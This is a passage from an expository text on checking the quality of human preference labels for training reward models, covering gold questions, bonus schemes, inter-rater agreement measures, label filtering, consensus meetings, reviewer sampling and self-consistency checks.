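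| 0.95 | 97.5% | over 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Twenty gold questions are enough to catch a rater who flips a coin, but the half-careful rater still passes 41% of the time. With 100 questions she passes 15% of the time, and at Potato's rate of one gold question in every 20 items, she would have to rate 2,000 items to answer them all. The lab can reduce that number only by raising the share of gold questions, which means paying for more answers it already has.

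A failure is also hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same score. A rater with perfect knowledge and an effort rate of 0.6 scores 80% on average. So does a rater who reads every item carefully but gets one in five wrong for lack of expertise. A careful expert would also score 80% if the answer key were wrong on one question in five.

### Letting a reward model choose the questions

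The formula assumes that the lab has two-way choices whose answers are known for certain, which are hard to find in preference data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a reward model to find them. The paper is a follow-up to *How Humans Help LLMs* by largely the same group.

The further the reward model's predicted probability is from ½, the more certain the model is about a pair. The lab ranks its pairs by this distance and takes the top ones as gold questions, ideally a few tens to a hundred. Experts can then remove unsuitable ones. Because the questions come from the lab's own data, they have the same format as the rest of the queue.

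Liu and colleagues tested the idea on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs when they looked only at the tenth it was most certain about. This is encouraging, but the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4, so that comparison was between two models. And 90% would be low for an answer key. If one key in ten were wrong, a perfectly careful rater would score 90% on average and would fail a 20-question test with a pass mark of 16 about 4% of the time. Experts could screen out some of the wrong keys. Screening matters most where earlier raters shared an error, because a reward model trained on their labels may be confidently wrong.

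The group then compared these questions with attention checks, using 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater saw nine pairs of answers to sensitive questions and chose the safer answer in each. Seven pairs were ordinary items with fairly clear answers, and two were tests. For 45 raters, the tests were pairs on which the reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, each with an added line labeling it an attention check and stating which response to select. Any rater who got both tests right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

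Raters who got both realistic gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the ordinary items, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. Among raters given attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between raters who passed and raters who failed was about 11 points with gold questions and 7 points with attention checks.

The result goes in the expected direction but is weak evidence. Each rater answered only seven ordinary items, so an 11-point gap amounts to less than one item per person. The two gaps differ by about four points, with a standard error of at least five points if the answers are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain the difference. Two test questions also do a poor job of separating careful raters from careless ones. A rater who flips a coin gets both right 25% of the time, and one who guesses half the time and otherwise answers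 correctly gets both right 56% of the time.

Liu and colleagues assigned the required response to each attention check at random, so a check could contradict the general instruction to choose the safer reply. In one example, the added line told raters to choose a reply that recommended posting hurtful comments about a former partner. A careful rater who followed the general instruction would have failed that check. Such failures would put careful raters in the "poor" group and narrow the gap between the groups, which would make attention checks look less useful than well-designed ones might be.

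### Bonuses and the pull of the pass mark

The Prolific raters received a bonus only if they passed. A removal threshold gives raters a similar incentive, with continued work as the bonus. Both papers use a principal-agent model, which is standard in economics when an employer can't observe effort directly. The lab sets the test, the base pay and the bonus. The rater sees the terms and chooses the effort rate that best balances expected pay against the trouble of working carefully.

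A longer test is much better for a rater who always works at the same level, somewhat above the pass mark, because her chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially with the number of gold questions n. But a rater who responds to incentives will notice that she can pass with less effort. In the table, a rater with an effort rate of 0.95 is almost certain to pass the 1,000-question test. If she lowers her effort rate to 0.65, she ignores 35% of her items instead of 5% and still has a 98% chance of passing and keeping the bonus.

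A rater can safely work closer to the pass mark when the test is longer. Liu and colleagues show that the effort she keeps in reserve shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n). The lab can raise the pass mark to get the effort it wants, but a rater who works at exactly that level is then close enough to the mark to fail sometimes by bad luck. Most people dislike this risk, so the lab has to pay them more.

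The lab therefore does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly. In the February 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues compare how quickly this loss shrinks under two pay schemes:

pass-or-fail bonus: loss proportional to 1/√(n log n)

pay that rises steadily with the gold score: loss proportional to 1/n

A lab with 100 gold questions would need 1,000 to cut the loss to a tenth with steadily rising pay, and about 5,400 with a bonus. The formulas describe how fast each scheme improves as tests get longer, but they don't show which is cheaper for a test of 20 questions.

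Pay that rises steadily with the score does better because each additional correct answer earns the same amount. Raters have no pass mark to drift towards, and one unlucky miss lowers their pay only slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that no other way of turning scores into pay can improve faster than 1/n. However, the May paper points out that a pass mark gives the lab clearer control over how much effort raters choose.

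The result depends on several assumptions. If raters cared only about their average pay, steadily rising pay would achieve the ideal outcome with any number of gold questions. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous range of effort more realistic, which seems right because a rater can cut effort very slightly, for example by reading one more item in a hundred a little less carefully.

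A rater must also have some idea of how likely she is to pass. If the vendor hides the gold questions and never shows her a score, she can't aim for the pass mark very accurately. Neither paper tests whether real raters ease off towards the pass mark, so this remains a prediction. The Prolific experiment couldn't test it because it used a single bonus scheme and the same number of gold questions for everyone.

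### Close calls

These checks work only for questions with a clear answer. Toloka says that checks that score raters as they work apply only to tasks with a single correct answer. For subjective questions, Appen suggests accepting more than one answer, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. On a five-point scale, accepting two answers raises a guesser's chance of passing from 20% to 40%. If raters were choosing between two model answers and both were accepted, everyone would pass.

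Liu and colleagues give an example of a pair with no clear winner, in which both replies trace the history of the bed from simple platforms to modern mattresses. If a lab used this pair as a gold question, it would mark many careful raters wrong.

The February paper provides a way to calculate how little such a question reveals. If a share a of careful raters would agree with the key, let c = 2a − 1. The information that one question provides about a rater's effort rate is then

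I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

For a rater with an effort rate of 0.8, a question provides 2.78 units of information if all careful raters agree with the answer key, 0.30 if 75% agree, and 0.01 if 55% agree. To learn as much about her as it would from questions with full agreement, the lab would need about nine times as many questions with 75% agreement, or 276 times as many with 55%.

Vendors therefore have good reason to use clear-cut questions, but the labels a lab most needs are often on close pairs. How much a reward model adjusts to a label depends on the difference between the label and the model's prediction. If the model already gives the first answer a 99.99% chance and the rater chooses it, the difference is 0.0001 and the model hardly changes. If the model gives it 50%, the difference is 0.5, or 5,000 times as large. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of the first kind as gold questions, so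 even careful labels on them would barely change the reward model.

Gold questions still protect the model against raters who answer at random, who do a lot of harm on clear pairs. A wrong label on a clear pair produces a difference of 0.9999 and pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. But a rater can score well on gold questions without being careful on close pairs.

If 30% of the pairs in a queue have an obvious winner, a rater can skim every pair, pick the obvious winners and flip a coin on the rest. She will score close to 100% on easy gold questions, which the formula would convert to an effort rate of nearly 1, yet her labels on the other 70% are worthless. More gold questions of the same kind would only make the lab more confident in her. Harder questions, which Scale AI recommends, would catch her if they had definite answers, such as a wrong drug dose in a well-written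 reply, but they wouldn't help with pairs that have no definite answer, such as the two replies about the bed.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. Careful people often disagree on this task, so to get questions with known answers for the main dataset, the researchers first had 15 people label the same excerpts. They turned four labels on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed into test questions, and gave each rater two of them among 20 ordinary excerpts.

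Raters failed 11.6% of the checks, about what one would expect if they had all been careful, since 7–13% of the original 15 raters had also disagreed with the majority on these labels. Some raters saw labels suggested by a language model and often adopted them. This significantly changed the overall distribution of labels, but Schroeder and colleagues found no significant change in how often raters failed the checks.

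## Agreement between raters

Close pairs have no answer key, so they can't serve as gold questions, but a vendor can still give the same pair to several raters and compare their labels. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters choose the same label. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality, partly because it is easy to calculate.

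### Correcting for chance

Two raters can also agree by chance, so vendors and researchers often report Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance that D2VBench used in its entry exam. If two labels are equally common, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, and a rate of 63% gives 0.26.

When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though raters usually agree. Scale explains this to its customers with an example in which two people each accept or reject the same 50 conference papers. They both accept 15, both reject 20 and disagree on 15, so they agree on 70%. Chance agreement, estimated from how often each person accepts a paper, is about 0.50, and kappa is 0.41. If they had instead both accepted 5 and both rejected 30, they would still agree on 70%, but kappa would fall to 0.22,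 because two people who reject most papers will often agree by chance.

The same thing happens when raters look for rare problems, such as dangerous answers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive. The three of them agreed on more than 85% of the labels in each, yet scored below 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa:

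α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if raters disagree more than chance would predict. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits a vendor whose raters each see different items. On graded scales, both measures can give more weight to larger gaps between ratings. With the common quadratic weighting, a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

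Neither measure can show why raters disagree. In the effort-rate model, two raters with the same effort rate η who see only clear-cut pairs agree with probability ½ + ½η², which makes kappa equal to η². A kappa of 0.46, which corresponds to 73% agreement, would mean an effort rate of 0.68, so each rater ignores about a third of her items. But two perfectly careful raters would also agree 73% of the time if people split 84 to 16 on every pair.

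### Where the thresholds come from

The usual thresholds for agreement predate chatbots by decades. In 1977, Landis and Koch called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's stricter cutoffs come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social research. Labelbox's *Inside the data factory* (2024) applies them to rating work, treating an alpha of at least 0.80 as satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 as a reason for caution, and anything lower as poor. Inel, Draws and Aroyo say in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that researchers still accept values close to 0.6.

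A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on one scale and "poor" on the other. Labelbox also says that a raw agreement rate above 75–80% is generally good, but when raters choose between two equally common options, 75% agreement is a kappa of only 0.5. Harvey and colleagues conclude that nobody has established what a good score is. Some researchers they interviewed pursued high agreement because other people expected it, even when they themselves thought it was a poor indicator of quality.

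### What labs have published

OpenAI published unusually full figures on agreement between raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an early project on summaries of Reddit posts. It published more in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. Anthropic published a figure for its first assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

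Three newer figures come from expert evaluation. *GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on professional work, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on clinicians who judged model answers. In *MKA* (2026), people checked the results of professional tasks against a rubric.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Items compared | Agreement rate |
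|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | Summaries from one model, without ties | 77% |
| | Researchers with one another | The same kind of summaries, without ties | 73% |
| | Raters with one another | Training data | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened raters with one another | Model answers; raters could skip unclear prompts | 72.6% |
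| | Unscreened raters with one another | Model answers | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Raters with researchers | About 320 pairs, without the weakest preferences | About 63% |
| *GDPval* | Professionals with one another | Finished work, over an hour per comparison | 71% |
| OpenAI | Clinicians with one another | Whether an answer was desirable | 71–77% |
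| *MKA* | Three raters with one another | Single pass-or-fail criteria | 99.8% |

OpenAI's summary raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, which is about as well as raters could be expected to do. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs of summaries to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A vendor could raise its agreement rate by giving its raters easier pairs, even if the raters got no better.

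OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT partly for agreement with its own researchers, but they agreed with one another less than a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The screening clearly didn't produce unusually high agreement, though this doesn't prove that it failed, since OpenAI also tested for sensitivity to harmful text.

Anthropic called the 63% agreement between its researchers and raters poor. It suspected that the 320 pairs were an unlucky sample, because its reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained on the raters' labels. This suggests that much of the raters' disagreement with the researchers was noise, which averaged out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

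OpenAI described the clinicians' agreement as "fair" but did not report what share of answers they rated desirable. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on that share. If they rated half the answers desirable, their 71–77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they rated 80% desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

The raters for *MKA* agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.996. But a rubric divides a broad judgment into small questions, such as whether a report contains a particular figure. Whoever wrote the rubric has already decided whether the report needs that figure, though people may still disagree about it.

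### How filtering raises the score

NVIDIA's results show how much agreement can depend on what researchers remove before measuring it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Scale AI had three to five raters compare each pair of answers. They used a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489.

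The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two steps apart. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest labels would span four steps, so the pair would be discarded. Kappa rose to 0.843, and then to 0.878 when the researchers also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This filtering raised agreement from moderate to almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale, although no rater had changed a label.

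Keeping only the most similar labels can produce high agreement even when raters answer at random. If five raters each choose between two answers by flipping a coin, at least three will give the same answer. A lab that keeps the three most similar labels will therefore find unanimous agreement on every pair, and kappa will be 1. The effect is weaker in NVIDIA's case, because raters had six options and many pairs had fewer than five raters, but it still raises measured agreement.

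*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an overall kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering but gives no figure for the raw labels. The multilingual subset had the lowest score, at 0.857. Its raters, from Translated, often chose "slightly better", while Scale AI's raters more often chose "better". NVIDIA suspects that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts.

This difference affects kappa because more widely spread labels raise the disagreement expected by chance. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two multilingual raters differed about as much as two raters in Scale's general subset (an average squared gap of 0.83 compared with 0.87). The lower kappa may therefore reflect more cautious rating.

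### Voting and weighting

Comparing raters' labels requires some items to be labeled by more than one rater. In its summary project, OpenAI sent most pairs of summaries to a single rater to get as many labels as possible, but drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. A lab that can afford three labels per item can take the majority. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

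OpenAI's data allow a rough test of whether raters' errors are independent. On pairs of summaries with enough shared labels, a single rater matched a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If the raters' errors were independent and the researcher was always right, the majority should have matched 81% of the time. But the researchers often disagreed with one another, and allowing for this lowers the expected figure to about 78%. The gain is therefore close to what independent errors would produce. However, a similar gain would appear if nobody had made a mistake and about one person in six had preferred the less popular summary.

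A simple majority can also waste a good rater. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the lab would do better to ask only the first. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the raters' reliability and the correct labels together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess for each item.
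2. Estimate from these guesses how often each rater is right. The full method does this separately for each kind of label.
3. Work out the most probable label for each item, giving reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For two equally common labels, a rater who is right with probability a has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so she outvotes them both. Vendors can also estimate reliability from gold questions. Scale did this for OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), maintaining a confidence model for each rater.

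Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose a pharmacist and four lay raters label 1,000 pairs. They all choose correctly on 900. In the other 100, the better-written reply contains a wrong dose, and only the pharmacist notices, so the majority is wrong on all 100. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate the lay raters' accuracy at 100% and the pharmacist's at 90%, when the lay raters' is actually 90% and the pharmacist's 100%. A rule that flags outlying raters would flag the pharmacist. Inel and colleagues warn that majority voting can eliminate correct answers that only a few raters gave.

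Adding raters on disputed items doesn't catch errors that the original raters share. Labelbox has two raters work independently and sends their disagreements to an expert. This saves money, because at an agreement rate of 73% only 27% of items need a third person. But if two of the lay raters did the work, the expert would see none of the 100 pairs with a wrong dose. The expert also wouldn't see items on which raters agree because they consulted the same chatbot.

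### Disagreement without mistakes

Careful raters may disagree because they want different things, but the methods above treat disagreement as error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual labels behind two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including labels that NVIDIA had removed from the public version of HelpSteer2. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with those labels included, and 0.268 for MultiPref, which had four raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed about the better answer on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

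The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 44% in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. About a fifth of disputed pairs had vague prompts that allowed two reasonable interpretations. Factual errors or broken output played a part in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref.

This is good evidence that rater mistakes are not the main source of disagreement, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their own classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. When two raters disagree over a long answer and a short one, they may have different tastes, or one may be choosing the longer answer without reading it.

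Expert raters can also disagree systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales. They used the same detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes. Their agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses instead of the raters. It was still only 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

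The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points, so chance errors are an unlikely explanation. In interviews, one put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Averaging their scores could produce a response policy that none of them would choose. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't estimate how common such differences are in the profession, but it shows that credentials, a rubric and training together don't guarantee agreement.

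A minimum agreement rate can remove careful raters for holding a minority preference while keeping a rater who often guesses. Suppose half the pairs in a queue have an obvious winner and the other half differ only in length. All the raters are careful, and 80% of them prefer short answers. A rater who prefers short answers agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 90% of pairs, and one who prefers long answers agrees on 60%. A new rater who prefers short answers but guesses on half her items would agree with the careful raters on 70%.

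If the vendor removes every rater whose agreement is below 65%, it keeps the careless rater and removes a fifth of the careful ones. The remaining careful raters will agree on every pair, so the lab will have no sign that any rater prefers long answers.

Majority voting hides minority opinions even when no raters are dismissed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels scored one answer above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was much better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

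### The case for thresholds

Labelbox, an annotation vendor, says instructions express the lab's view of a good answer, so raters who follow them should give similar labels. Low agreement most likely means the instructions or the training were poor. This argument is convincing where the instructions settle the question. For example, if a guide says to mark down a chatbot that pretends to be human, two raters who disagree about whether to penalise "as a chef, I like it" can't both be following the guide.

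Better instructions can greatly increase agreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. *Safe RLHF* reports that raters agreed on 61.65% of pairs when asked for one overall preference, but on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when asked about each separately. Some raters probably agreed about both qualities but disagreed about which mattered more.

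Labelbox's remedies for low agreement are training, clearer guidelines and examples, which fit these findings. Scale says it sets the level of agreement it expects according to how subjective the task is. It says it also uses gold questions, because raters can agree on a wrong answer. Harvey and colleagues cite research on other managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of large groups of raters and refused to pay them.

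Clearer rules can also raise agreement while making the labels less useful. If a lab told raters always to choose the shorter of two correct answers, many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found would disappear, but the labels would reflect only the lab's rule. Vendors may have a financial reason to prefer such rules. Labelbox promises that customers pay only for data that meets agreed standards, so it could lose money over legitimate disagreement if a contract sets a minimum level of agreement between raters.

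There is little direct evidence on whether removing raters with low agreement improves models. OpenAI tried it in the summary project, and it didn't help the reward model. Including even the labels in which raters had expressed low confidence worked better than leaving them out. However, OpenAI was already dismissing its worst raters, so we can infer little from this about a workforce with many spammers.

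NVIDIA's results give more support to filtering. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which reward models trained on the heavily filtered HelpSteer2 data scored above 80% on difficult pairs, while similar models trained on three earlier datasets, including Anthropic's, scored no higher than 60%. The datasets also differed in their prompts and in the quality of the answers, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

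Some raters may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion when asked for one. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether content was harmful flipped on 18.6% of prompts. An agreement threshold would remove a different group, because an inconsistent rater can still agree with the majority fairly often, and a very consistent rater can hold an unusual view.

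The rule a lab uses can change what the model learns, so outsiders need to know why the lab chose it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

### Consensus meetings at Google

Some vendors ask raters to meet to resolve their disagreements. Varsha Bansal described this practice among Google's raters in a September 2025 Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). According to a worker at Google's contractor GlobalLogic, several raters received the same case, and those whose ratings differed met to reach consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

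This account comes from one anonymous worker among the ten current and former workers Bansal interviewed. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. That statement doesn't address the complaint about the meetings. Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, said that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway a group's decision.

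Discussion can improve labels because a rater who spotted an error, such as a wrong dose, can point it out to one who missed it. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65–80% of summary pairs, depending on difficulty, when they worked separately, and on about 95% when they discussed them. The increase could come from correcting oversights, deferring to a confident colleague, or both.

Raters who lack the necessary knowledge may have only each other's confidence to judge by. Another GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that he had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of the topics. Tight time limits would make it even harder for a rater to defend an unpopular answer.

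If the vendor records only the label that raters settle on after discussion, their agreement rate will be 100%, even if some of them gave in to the loudest person rather than the better argument. If the vendor also kept each rater's original label, the lab could see who usually changes their answer, and an expert could check whether a sample of those changes were improvements.

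## Review by other people, repeated items and written reasons

Raters who settle a disagreement among themselves may all be wrong, so vendors also pay reviewers to read finished work. A reviewer sees what the rater decided and can approve it, correct it or send it back.

### What reviewers do

Some contractors on OpenAI's projects check other contractors. Part of their job is to catch raters who use AI, and an internal document that Cox obtained refers to them writing feedback and comments. Katya's finished tasks at Mercor also went to reviewers, and each batch in the Safe RLHF project went through two rounds of review.

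Reviewing every item makes sense when a task takes a rater hours and a reviewer can check it in minutes. But checking a comparison properly takes about as long as making it, because the reviewer also has to read both answers. A vendor that checked every comparison would pay for each label twice, so it has good reason to check only a sample.

Suppose a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, 20 of them careless, and a reviewer checks a random 5%. The sample has about a 36% chance of containing none of the 20. If the reviewer recognises only half of the careless labels she sees, the chance that she catches none that week rises to 60%.

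Review also fails when bad work arrives faster than reviewers can read it. Landymore relays the account of a former queue manager at Scale AI's Remotasks platform, who remembered receiving 800 spammers at once. If each spammer had submitted ten tasks a day and each task took five minutes to review, Scale would have needed about 83 reviewers working eight hours a day just to check the spammers' work.

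HumanSignal, the company behind the annotation software Label Studio, recommends in its guide *Scaling AI Data Quality* that reviewers return faulty tasks with a short comment. The comment should name the rule, point to the part that breaks it and show a correct version. If reviewers keep writing the same comment, the vendor should change the instructions. HumanSignal also advises managers to look at speed and rejections together, since a rater who gets faster without more rejections may simply have become good at the job.

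A worker at Outlier, Scale AI's rating platform, says in the Glassdoor review *Not a scam, but still not great* that raters couldn't ask reviewers to explain their feedback. Missing one small detail could ruin a rater's score, and the rater couldn't redo the task. The worker also says that people often lost their place on a project within days because nobody would answer questions about unclear instructions.

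This is one anonymous review, so it can't show how common the problem is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, also lists unclear evaluation metrics among their working conditions. If the vendor lowers a rater's score without returning the task, she can't correct it and may repeat the mistake. The score may also be based on very few tasks. If a reviewer has read only five of them, one rejection lowers her approval rate to 80%.

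### Who checks the reviewers

Reviewers are often raters themselves. An Outlier job advertisement on a University of Miami careers site describes one role that combines assessing AI-written text, reviewing other writers' work and writing original answers. One listed position, in technical writing, paid up to $30 an hour depending on expertise.

How a vendor pays reviewers can affect how carefully they read. A reviewer paid a fixed fee per task earns more per hour by approving, because a rejection requires an explanation. If nine tasks in ten are acceptable, she can approve everything unread and still be right 90% of the time. Her chance-corrected agreement with a careful reviewer would be zero, but a manager would discover this only by having someone else read the same tasks.

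A second reviewer helps most when she catches errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 70% of errors, 9% get past both, but if both miss the same errors, 30% get through and the vendor has paid for a second review that found nothing new. For example, two reviewers without training in pharmacology may both approve a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug.

The vendor could instead plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI while developing an AI reviewer. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record what was wrong. Other contractors, from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the code without knowing about the bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They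 could run the code and look things up, and the median review took about 50 minutes.

Even so, these reviewers caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than two AI models did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked specialised knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library. Some of the bugs were also hard to find. This result is better evidence about review than an approval rate, because the researchers knew what each reviewer should have found. But the bugs were harder to spot than most natural mistakes, so the result doesn't show what share of ordinary errors reviewers miss.

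The experiment also gives a reason not to let people grade their own work. Contractors usually gave their own bug descriptions higher marks than independent raters did.

### How many labels an expert has to check

Preference labels have no known correct answer, unlike planted bugs, whose locations are known, so a reviewer can only compare the rater's opinion with her own. Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert would have to check to tell whether a rater is careful.

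They first consider a test that is better than any real vendor could run. The tester knows, for every pair, what share p of careful people would prefer the first answer. She has to tell a rater with a low effort rate η₀ from one with a high effort rate η₁. Two errors are possible: passing the careless rater and failing the careful one. However cleverly the tester uses the n labels, the two error rates add up to at least

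½ · exp(−n·D)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two raters' labels look on an average pair. It is large on clear pairs and tiny on close ones, because on close pairs even a careful rater's label is almost a coin flip.

For example, a tester may want to tell a fully careful rater (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of her items (η = 0.8). If 90% of careful people prefer the first answer on each pair, the tester needs at least 55 labels to bring the sum of the two error rates down to 10%. If only 55% prefer it, the tester needs about 8,000.

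Liu and colleagues then applied the formula to four real preference datasets, using probabilities that came with the data or were estimated with preference models. For PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, the ideal tester would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. For Skywork, she would need far fewer because most pairs had a clear winner.

A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would therefore need a few hundred of them checked. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay experts for this could have them do the rating instead, though it would then have to check whether the experts were careful.

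A real expert doesn't know how careful people in general would divide. She labels the pair herself, and the vendor counts how often the rater agrees with her. The expected agreement rate is

(1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ is the average over all pairs of c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where pₑ is the probability that the expert prefers the first answer. The value of c is 1 when careful raters and the expert are all certain to choose the same answer, 0 when either side is evenly split, and negative when the expert is more likely to choose the answer that most careful raters reject.

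The table shows how many labels the expert must check to tell η = 1 from η = 0.8 with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The numbers hold if careful people split in the same proportion on every pair and the expert is as likely as anyone else to prefer the less popular answer.

| Careful people divide | c̄ | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
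| 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 82% | about 76% | about 440 |
| 77 to 23 | 0.3 | 65% | 62% | about 2,800 |
| 66 to 34 | 0.1 | 55% | 54% | about 27,000 |

At c̄ = 0.3, the expert would have to relabel almost three weeks of the rater's work. Even telling a careful rater from one who flips a coin on every pair would take about 115 labels, compared with five on pairs with an undisputed winner.

Measuring a rater's agreement with one expert takes so many more labels than the ideal test because it counts every disagreement equally. Picking the second answer is good evidence of carelessness if 95% of people prefer the first, but almost no evidence if 55% do. Sometimes the disagreement arises because the expert, not the rater, has the unusual preference.

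If the verdict of a panel of experts always matched the majority of careful people, c̄ in the third row would rise from 0.3 to about 0.54, and about 700 labels would be enough. But several experts would have to read each pair.

The same formula applies when a reviewer overrules raters on close pairs. At c̄ = 0.3, a perfectly careful rater disagrees with the expert on 35% of items, and a rater who flips a coin disagrees on 50%. A reviewer who replaces every label she disagrees with will therefore overturn 35% of the careful rater's labels. The final labels will then reflect the reviewer's preferences, although the lab paid for the judgments of many people.

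Written answers and factual ratings are easier to review because the reviewer can look up a drug dose or run a piece of code, and one such check may be enough to reject a task. The sample sizes above apply to comparisons where the reviewer can't make such a check.

### Comparing a rater with herself

A vendor can avoid the problem of differing tastes by showing a rater some of the same pairs twice, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring. The software picks n of her items at random, puts copies elsewhere in her queue, and counts how often her two labels match. A rater who prefers long answers should prefer them both times, even if the expert prefers short ones.

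Careful people sometimes change their minds, so the formula includes a term δ (the Greek letter delta). A careful rater gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. A rater who guesses matches herself half the time. The expected rate of matching labels is

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

Suppose a careful rater matches her own earlier label 95% of the time, which makes δ equal to 0.1. A rater with an effort rate of 0.8 will match her own earlier label 86% of the time. The vendor needs about 107 repeated items, and no expert, to tell the two raters apart with a 5% chance of error each way. Doing the same with expert labels would take about 2,800 of them at c̄ = 0.3. If one item in 20 were a repeat, a rater who labels 1,000 items a week would supply enough repeats in just over two weeks.

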